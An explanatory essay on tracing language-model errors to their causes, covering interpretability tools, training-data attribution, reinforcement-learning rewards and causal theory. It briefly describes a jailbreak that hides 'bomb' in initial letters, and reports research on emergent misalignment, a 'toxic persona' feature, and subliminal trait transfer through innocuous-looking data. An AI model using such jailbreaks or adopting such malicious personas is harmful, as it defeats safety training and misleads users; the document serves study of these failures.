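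Graphs also normally show only active features, but an error may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. In one attempt to get round the safety training, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The model spelled out the word and began to give instructions before it refused. The graph showed that the model had worked out the letters separately and represented the whole word only after writing it. But the graph didn't show why the refusal features stayed inactive for the next few words. To find out, the researchers had to guess which features should have been active and test them.

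Finally, a replacement can give the right output by a different mechanism. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but grew further apart over the following layers. A graph is therefore most useful for suggesting an experiment on the original model. If nobody has run that experiment, the shop shouldn't treat the graph as an explanation of the refund.

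### From bad answers to a remedy

The clearest case of researchers tracing an error from symptom to correction involves fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, was surprising because the harmful examples covered such a narrow subject.

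OpenAI investigated the effect in GPT-4o and published the results in June 2025. It also found the effect after training on bad health or legal advice, and after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. To look for a cause, its researchers applied a sparse autoencoder with about two million features to a middle layer of the model. They compared activations before and after the bad training and listed the features whose activation had increased most. Several corresponded to characters who behave badly. One, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined.

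An increase alone wouldn't show that the feature caused the bad answers, so the researchers also steered the model by adding or removing the feature's direction in its activations as it ran. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model more misaligned, and steering away from it reduced the misalignment. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a general character that the model could already represent, which affected its answers on other subjects.

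OpenAI reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. A developer who had only seen the bad answers could have tried the same retraining without knowing about the feature. The investigation was useful mainly because it explained why the problem spread and gave developers something to monitor in other models. It may also explain why so few examples were needed, if they mostly had to weaken one shared pattern instead of correcting each subject separately.

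OpenAI's later paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, complicates this explanation. It looks at the features that decreased most after the bad training. Several correspond to a helpful assistant, and the researchers found that they help cause good behaviour. So the training seems to have weakened a good influence as well as strengthening a bad one, and researchers who looked only at the features that increased would have missed the weakening.

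Comparing two models also requires a version from before the fault appeared, and a feature may change a lot without affecting the answer in question. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) instead uses attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the bad answer itself. That is closer to what the shop would need, since it has one wrong refund and may not have an earlier model that handled the case correctly. As with attribution patching, someone would still have to change the suspected feature to confirm the estimate.

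### Concepts the model doesn't write down

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a method for identifying concepts a model could express in words, whether or not it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) calls this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of slopes. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the patterns it identifies, collectively, the J-space.

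According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. J-space patterns are smaller than others in the network, but they have a causal role in multi-step tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities.

An investigator could use the lens to see whether the concept of membership became active when the shop's agent read "account: active", even if the agent never mentioned it. This would be useful when the written reasoning is missing or unreliable. But because the lens relies on averages, finding the concept wouldn't prove that it affected this particular refund. To test that, the investigator would have to remove the concept and rerun the decision.

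The J-space also plays little part in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. An error in one of these automatic processes might not show up there. For example, a false fact about Karpathy could be harder to find with this lens than a mistaken step in a plan.

### Which methods have worked on production models

Much of the evidence about accuracy comes from open or experimental models, while the best-known explanations come from commercial models. The table separates the two for the work described here.

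| Method | Production models | Open or experimental models |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching and its approximations | No result in these studies | Components that affect the choice of a name, fact or verb form, in models with up to 32 billion weights |
| Attribution graphs | The invented Karpathy paper and the Dallas question, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The 50% match between replacement and original, in an 18-layer model |
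| Features compared before and after fine-tuning | The toxic persona in GPT-4o | Similar persona features in Llama and Qwen |
| Jacobian lens | Concepts that Claude uses in tasks with several steps | A small reproduction on an open model |

The Llama and Qwen result comes from *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a project that began before its researchers knew of OpenAI's work. The persona explanation is more convincing because this separate group found similar features in other companies' models. The reproduction of the Jacobian lens, described in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, is much more limited evidence.

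Anthropic and OpenAI investigated their own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same networks without access to the weights, but they can test the methods on other networks. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. This supports the method in general, but the explanation of the invented Karpathy paper still depends on Anthropic's own experiments.

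## Tracing an error to the training data

Overwriting activations can show that the shop's model links active accounts with memberships, but not where it learned the link. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without a suspected text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent still pays. For training example i, the quantity to measure is

effect of removing i = f(model trained without i) − f(model trained on everything)

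where f is any number that describes the output, such as the score the model gives to "she is a member". Researchers call this the leave-one-out effect.

Measuring the effect of every training example on a model takes one complete training run per example. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used a small language model, with 124 million weights, trained on about 2.4 million stretches of text, so a full search would have taken about 2.4 million training runs. They instead tested three short passages, which still took 32 runs. Early in training, they replaced one stretch of text with another that contained the passage, then compared the model with one that had been identical up to that point.

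Two of the passages were readable prose. Fifty training steps after seeing one of them, models gave its words about 4% more probability than models that hadn't seen it. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. This is fairly convincing for one passage, but for the other their test could only have detected an effect nearly twice as large as the original effect. A developer who removed a single suspect page might therefore see no change in the finished model, even if the model had briefly learned from that page.

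### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The method calculates what would happen if one example counted very slightly less, then extends that result in a straight line to the point where the example doesn't count at all.

Let θ be the model's weights, n the number of training examples, and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on example i, which is high when the model predicts that example badly. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss, L(θ), as small as possible. If example i counts less by a small amount ε, training minimises L(θ) − ε ℓᵢ(θ) instead. Setting ε to 1/n removes the example. The estimate then follows in four steps:

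1. At the original minimum, the slope of L is zero for every weight.
2. The new minimum is a small distance δ away. The slope of L − ε ℓᵢ is zero there, so the slope of L must equal ε gᵢ. Here gᵢ is the example gradient, a list that gives the slope of ℓᵢ for each weight.
3. Close to a minimum, the slope of L is roughly Hδ. H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope for each weight changes when any weight moves. So Hδ ≈ ε gᵢ, and therefore δ ≈ ε H⁻¹gᵢ, where H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian.
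4. Moving the weights by δ changes the output by about qᵀδ. Here q is the query gradient, which lists the slope of f for each weight, and qᵀδ means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.

Putting these together gives

estimated effect of removing i = (1/n) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

A model with two weights, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it scores a customer for membership as

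score = a × (has an active account) + b × (has paid the scheme's fee)

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The training labels are 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and the loss is half the squared error. Training on the four records in the table below gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. A customer like the one with the coat, who has an active account but hasn't paid the fee, scores 0.4 when she should score 0.

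Record A describes such a customer and wrongly labels her a member. Its gradient is (0.4 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.6, 0). The Hessian has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and its inverse has rows (1.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 2.4), so H⁻¹g = (−0.96, 0.48). The query gradient is (1, 0), because the score for this customer equals a. The estimated effect of removing record A is therefore ¼ × (−0.96) = −0.24.

| Record | Active account | Fee paid | Label | Estimated change in her score | Change after retraining |
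|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Member | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| B | Yes | No | Not a member | +0.16 | +0.27 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Member | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| D | No | Yes | Member | +0.04 | +0.10 |

The estimates correctly pick out record A as the source of the error, but they are all too small, because removing a quarter of the data isn't a slight change. If the data contained ten copies of each record, the estimate for removing one copy of A would be −0.024 and the true effect −0.025.

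Record D shows what the Hessian contributes. D doesn't involve an active account, so its gradient doesn't overlap with the query gradient, and a method that only compared the two would give D a score of zero. But without D, training would put less weight on the fee and more on active accounts to fit record C.

### What large models require

The formula can't be used directly on a large model. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. It may also have no inverse, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the first step of the derivation doesn't hold. The usual fix for the missing inverse is damping, which adds a small constant to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed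 to measure.

A method called EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable by treating each layer separately and building its part of the table from two much smaller tables. One summarises the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time.

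The example gradients are a problem too, because each is as large as the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts a single gradient at about 62 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion weights. Its method, EOGP, reduces this to about 116 kilobytes by keeping only the directions that matter most for influence estimates and storing one bit for each. Computing and storing each compressed gradient takes about a quarter of a second on one high-end processor. At that rate, a million fine-tuning examples would take about three days, but a billion documents from the original training data would take nearly eight years, though the work could be split across many processors.

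### Checking the estimates against retraining

The standard check is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model each time, and compare the ranking of the actual results with the ranking the method predicted. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and a score around 0 means they are unrelated.

Training itself is partly random, since the starting weights and the order of the data vary, and this lowers the score of even a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relation for a closely related correlation:

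measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of retrainings for each removal, and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the data. The estimate of λ for a small image classifier was 3.43, so a method with a true score of 0.5 would appear to score 0.24 with one retraining and 0.39 with five. The estimates for two language models were only 0.19 and 0.39, so the distortion was much smaller. The paper also shows how to estimate and correct for the chance variation, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

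*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. It estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which is what someone investigating one model's error wants to know. MAGIC needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It goes back through the training run from the last update to the first, calculates how much each example affected the output through each update, and adds up the results.

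MAGIC's predictions were very accurate. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, with a random 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC scored 0.97 while earlier methods did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods scored 0.25. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, because they predict the average result over many training runs rather than the result of one fixed run.

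MAGIC is still a straight-line estimate, and its accuracy falls when researchers remove as much as 20% of the data. It also works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so a developer may have to alter the procedure first. Analysing one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which is practical for a small fine-tuning run but not for the original training of a large commercial model.

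Much of the work in 2026 tries to reduce this computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method based on the fact that one pass back through training can analyse a weighted mixture of many outputs. SPELL chooses the mixtures, then estimates the influences on each output separately. For 500 outputs of a small language model, SPELL scored 0.55 with 100 passes, while MAGIC scored 0.995 with 500. Using fewer passes helps in a survey of many outputs, but someone investigating one refund is better off using MAGIC, the exact method, because it needs only one pass for a single output.

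*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods that need less compute, using a test that requires no retraining. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could only have learned a fact from the documents that stated it. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, and 45% when 50 documents stated each fact in different words. TRAK, another well-known method, fell from about 90% to under 10%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing.

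Part of the reason is that the usual gradient for each word contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the word that states the fact counts for only a hundredth of what it otherwise would. The method then averages that word with everything else in the document. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The share of right documents that were found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In another test, on a different set of facts, they retrained a model without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest. Factual accuracy fell by 30% with the original ranking and by 46% with the improved one, so the change helped to find documents that affected what the model learned.

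| Method | Language model | How researchers checked it | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | Retraining without a random 1% of the data | Score of 0.97 | 3–5 times the cost of training, for each output |
| SPELL | 92 million weights, fine-tuned | Retraining without a random 1% of the data | Score of 0.55 | 100 passes through training for 500 outputs |
| EK-FAC, improved | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | Invented facts | Nearly all the right documents, on the easier of two tasks | Part of a 2,400 GPU-hour comparison of many methods |
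| EOGP | OLMo 2, up to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned | Agreement with EK-FAC | Closer than other compressed methods | About 0.25 seconds and 116 kilobytes per example, for the largest model |

The OLMo 2 result shows only that a compressed estimate resembles an uncompressed one. Heo and colleagues checked EOGP against retraining on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that was practical to retrain, and it did better there than the other compressed methods. All four rows also concern fine-tuning. If the shop's model learned its mistaken association from web pages during its original training, these results are little guide to how accurately anyone could trace it.

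### Searching for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words the model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this across trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The system splits the model's answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. A sorted index called a suffix array makes this fast.
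3. It adjusts the ends of each match so that they don't cut through a word.
4. It discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". A match like this proves that the words were in the training data, which no influence estimate can do. A long, unusual match is also good evidence of copying. But the search misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

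A more basic limitation is that a document can contain a claim without being the reason the model makes it. Suppose one forum post says "an active account means you are a member", and thousands of shop pages use the two terms interchangeably without saying so. A text search would find the post, but if the developer deleted it and retrained the model, the model would probably make the same mistake because the shop pages would still teach it the association. A model can also state something that no document contains. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work in which models recalled facts whose two subjects never appeared together in training. That work attributes the recall partly to what the models had learned from related facts.

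Sindlinger and colleagues examined the difference. They trained small models with and without all the sentences that showed a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, to confirm that the models had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked which sentences the influence methods picked. On average these sentences were relevant, but they didn't always show the property itself.

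An influence ranking can be wrong when it disagrees with a text search. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Other documents may have mattered more, or the estimates may have been wrong. In Yu and colleagues' experiment the estimates were clearly wrong, since only the documents stating a fact could have taught it, and a keyword search found them much more reliably. A developer might reasonably use both methods to collect suspect documents, then retrain a small model with and without them.

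### When the cause is a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts at a task, not on documents to imitate. If the shop's agent learned to say yes too readily this way, the cause is the scoring rule.

Suppose the developer uses customers' ratings as the reward, and the model makes two attempts at the refund request. It gets 5 points for paying and 2 for refusing. A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of its group, which is 3.5 here. Paying scores 1.5 above the average, so training makes it more likely and refusing less likely. Now suppose the developer subtracts 4 points for payments that break the policy. The scores become 1 and 2, so training on the same two attempts makes refusing more likely instead. The text of the attempts is identical in both cases, so nobody could find the cause by reading them.

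Influence methods can still estimate which attempts had the most effect, but the results so far are unreliable. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a known behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion weights, then tried to trace it. Much of the apparent success was spurious. Ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Results for single attempts also changed from one run to the next.

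Another difficulty is that the model produces its own training data as it learns. Removing one attempt slightly changes the model and therefore its later attempts, but the influence formula assumes that the other examples stay the same. Scores for single attempts may still be accurate enough for less demanding purposes. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses them to filter out attempts that may contain spurious reasoning, and a wrong score there usually just wastes an attempt. Changing the reward and training again is a better way to find out why a model misbehaves.

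### Traits that the data doesn't show

Training data can pass on a trait to a model without any visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune another model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, or gives replies such as "Purrfect!", although the fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

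The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. How widely it applies is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But the paper focuses on open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

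This is harder to trace than emergent misalignment, where reading the training examples could at least reveal insecure code. Here a text search for "cat" finds nothing, and a reviewer would see only harmless-looking numbers. Influence functions don't depend on what a text means, so in principle they could still detect the effect. But if thousands of number sequences each contribute a little, no single one will stand out.

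The origin of the data is likely to be a better clue than its content. Nobody would have a reason to suspect the numbers unless the developer had recorded which model generated each data set and what instructions that model had. With those records, an investigator can ask the same teacher for new numbers without the instruction about cats and train a second student on them. If only the first student likes cats, the instruction to the teacher was the cause.

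### What outsiders can do

An outsider with a model's weights can calculate the query gradient, but needs the training data to calculate the formula's other gradients, one for each training example. The usual ways of estimating the Hessian also require that data. MAGIC has to reconstruct the training run step by step, with the same data in the same order. OLMoTrace needs no gradients, but it can only search data that is available. Much of the work on large models therefore uses OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data.

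The shop rents its model, so it has neither the weights nor the training data. It could search the public web for pages that confuse accounts with memberships, but it couldn't tell whether the developer had trained on them. It could also fine-tune a small open model on those pages and see whether it makes the same mistake. That would show that such pages can cause the error, but not that they caused it in the rented model. Tracing the error would be much easier if the shop had fine-tuned a model on its own customer-service records, because it would have all of that data and could afford to retrain the model without the suspect examples.

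## Errors that have no single source

Most tests described so far change one suspected cause and check whether the error disappears. These tests can miss the cause even when an investigator has a complete record and full access to the network. Suppose three attention heads in the shop's model each copy "active" from the customer's record, and any one is enough to make the agent pay.

| Heads switched off | What the agent does |
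|---|---|
| None | Pays |
| Any one | Pays |
| Any two | Pays |
| All three | Refuses |

The heads together account for the refund, but an investigator who switches them off one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. She could test groups instead, but 100 heads make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and she doesn't know how large the group needs to be.

### Causes that are each enough

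Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe the same problem in an election that a candidate wins 11–0. If any one voter had switched sides, he would still have won 10–1, so by the simple test no vote caused his victory. If he had won 6–5, each of his six votes would have counted as a cause.

Their solution builds on a definition of "actual cause", the cause of one particular event, that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed in 2001. It allows the investigator to change other things before testing the suspected cause. In outline, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

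1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. After some set of changes to other things, the outcome still happens with X but doesn't happen without it.
3. X includes nothing unnecessary. If someone throws a rock at a bottle and sneezes, the throw alone is the cause of the breakage.

If five voters in the 11–0 election switch sides, the result is 6–5 and depends on each of the remaining six votes. Every vote for the winner is therefore an actual cause of the win. Likewise, with two of the heads off, the agent pays if the third is on and refuses if it is off, so each head is an actual cause of the refund.

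Chockler and Halpern then measure how close each cause was to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on X. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

| Cause | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One voter in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 |
| One of the three heads | 2 | 1/3 |
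| One voter in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 |
| One voter in a 1001–0 win | 500 | 1/501 |

These numbers aren't shares of a total, since the six voters in the 6–5 win each have a degree of 1. They also don't measure the size of a contribution. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. The voter with 3 votes has a degree of 1/2, because his votes become decisive if the other voter splits hers 4–4. He would still have a degree of 1/2 if he had one vote and she had 1,000. An investigator should therefore report the degree alongside a measure of size, such as the share of the score gap that patching a head restores.

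### Causes with a backup

The simple test also fails when one cause acts and another is ready to take over. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The refund would be a similar case if the shop had an overnight program that paid any claim the agent left open. The agent's payment would still have caused the loss, even though the shop would have lost the £240 without it.

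The Halpern–Pearl definition handles this case correctly only if the investigator describes it in enough detail. If she records only who threw, she can't distinguish Suzy from Billy, and both throws count as causes. If she also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that any claim about an actual cause holds only relative to a particular model of the situation. The shop's log therefore has to show which program sent the money.

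Halpern later narrowed the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the investigator may now hold other things fixed only at the values they actually had. The narrower definition still identifies Suzy's throw as a cause. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and takes away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

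The result for the three heads is different under the narrower definition. All three were on, so she has to leave two on while she tests the third, and only the three together count as the cause, not any one alone. This result is probably more useful to somebody who wants to prevent the error, because the agent refuses only when all three are off.

### Networks that compensate for missing parts

Real networks have backups too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described language models in which later components compensated when researchers removed an earlier one, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied the effect further. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates it with a simple equation, in which an early component passes on a signal x, a later one adds f, and the output is

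y = x + f

The paper compares two ways y can stay the same when researchers set x to zero. The table shows both for a signal of 2.

| Case | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair, normal run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, x removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Erasure, normal run | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, x removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In self-repair, the later component supplies the signal when the early one doesn't. In erasure, the later component always cancels the early one's signal, so it never reaches the output. Removing the early component x leaves the output y unchanged in both cases, even though x produced all of y under self-repair and none of it under erasure. The change in the later component f doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because f rises by 2 in both. Removing both components does distinguish them, since y then falls from 2 to 0 under self-repair and stays at 0 under erasure.

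Under self-repair, the investigator can also hold f at its normal value of 0, much as she held Billy's miss fixed. Removing x then changes y from 2 to 0, which shows that x produced the output. But removing x from the working model wouldn't fix the error, because the backup would take over and the agent would still pay.

Layers also adjust to each other when nobody has removed anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the numbers that neighbouring layers add to a model's running total. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, the average was around −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. The pattern didn't appear in Phi or GPT-2. Researchers have tested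 several tracing methods on GPT-2, and those results may not carry over to models whose layers correct each other.

Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution up and down to check that the next layer was responding to it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this compensation may be separate from the corrections layers normally make.

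The corrections are selective. When a direction was among the strongest in a layer's contribution, the next layer tended either to cancel it completely or to strengthen it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a layer produces several interpretations of a word and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. If so, a membership feature could be active in layer 12 of the shop's model, disappear in layer 13 and have no effect on the refund.

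### Several explanations that pass the same tests

When an investigator finds parts that matter, more than one account of what they do may fit. For example, a small network might flag a return when exactly one of two records lists the coat. It might check that at least one record lists the coat and then exclude the case where both do. Or it might check separately whether the coat is only in the first record and whether it is only in the second, then combine the results. Both accounts predict the right output for all four possible inputs.

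Looking inside the network may not show which account is right. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that the field's own criteria don't always lead to a unique explanation. They studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. Different circuits, meaning connected subsets of a network's parts, could each reproduce the behaviour alone. Different algorithms could match the internal computation perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit equally well in several places.

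Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, because even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't single out one answer. Repeating the same tests therefore won't help, but an investigator can look for a new input or a change to the network for which the accounts predict different results, and test it. If the accounts predict the same results for everything she might want to do, she may not need to choose between them.

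*Explanation Multiplicity* combines seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make in different ways, and concludes that evidence from circuits doesn't hold up when those choices vary. The differences between the resulting circuits matter because a functional test showed that the circuits weren't interchangeable. The paper also cites Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the test. A company could therefore report one circuit to a regulator as the cause of an error when an equally careful analyst would have reported another.

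An analyst could repeat the work with several reasonable settings and report only the parts that every circuit shares. This would remove many accidental findings, but in the refund case it would leave nothing to report, because each of the three heads forms a sufficient circuit on its own and the three circuits have no head in common.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Another option is to choose the smallest circuit that reproduces the error. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard such circuits are to find. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the full network on a single input without the rest of the network.

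Trying every set of neurons soon becomes impossible as a network grows. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem and many variants are NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Limiting the network's depth doesn't generally remove the difficulty, and for many variants even finding a good approximation is intractable.

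They also identify an easier target, the quasi-minimal circuit. This reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to the circuit, but it may include others that aren't needed. An investigator can find one by putting the neurons in any order and removing them from the front. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. With the three heads, however, the essential part would be whichever head came last in the order.

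A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the networks people use are hard to analyse. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes this point about a theorem Blum and Rivest published in 1992. They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with only two hidden neurons can fit a given set of examples. Developers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights. Training may likewise give networks a structure that makes their circuits easier to find.

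Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know little about which cases are typical, and that experiments with existing methods suggest the real problems are at least as hard. The experimental argument is weaker, since a method can return a misleading circuit for other reasons, such as self-repair. The proofs also cover networks without attention, which make up only part of a language model. An investigator may not need the smallest circuit, because she can still use a larger one to find where to try a correction.

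### Where investigators stop

Some safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, and Richard Cook, a physician who wrote about failures in complex systems, argued that serious accidents usually have several contributing causes. On this view, the "root cause" in a report is often just where the investigators stopped asking why.

In the refund case, the agent mistook an active account for a membership because the record was ambiguous. An engineer might have reused a label from the login system, for example. The mistake cost money because the payment system didn't check membership. The shop can't see inside the model, so it might stop tracing the error at the label and call that the root cause. The model's developer can't change the shop's database, so it might stop at the association in the network and call that the root cause instead.

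People who agree on the facts may still disagree about the source of an error. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) cites experimental evidence that people's judgments about causes are subjective even when they agree on how each part of a situation affects the others.

The best reply to Leveson and Cook is that intervening at one cause can be useful even when there are others. A membership check in the payment system would stop the refund whichever of the three heads carried the signal, and whichever account of the network was right. The shop can test this by rerunning the agent, without showing where the error began. But the same misreading could cause errors in other tasks.

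### The dispute over explaining networks

People disagree about how much of this difficulty better tools could remove. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei argued that companies could then look for deception directly and block whole classes of attack, instead of discovering each attack by trial and error. He also argued that they could use AI for decisions that the law requires them to explain, such as mortgage assessments.

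Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 2027 goal is also limited to detecting problems, which is easier than tracing them. Even if a monitor detected that the shop's agent tends to approve doubtful refunds, it might not show which parts of the network are responsible.

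Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may have to fit into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will also tend to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

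Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They describe a months-long study of Chinchilla in which researchers found components that seemed to perform a task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working with patterns of activity across many neurons instead. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that single components reveal little.

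The argument about size is a strong objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, but a weaker one to explaining a single error. Nobody can summarise all of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its invention of a Karpathy paper had a short, partly tested explanation. Their judgment that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" also looks too harsh, since OpenAI published its toxic persona result the following month. That August, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were increasing fast. Still, investigators can't know in advance whether an error will have a short explanation, and an odd refund may be the sort of unusual case that a summary leaves out.

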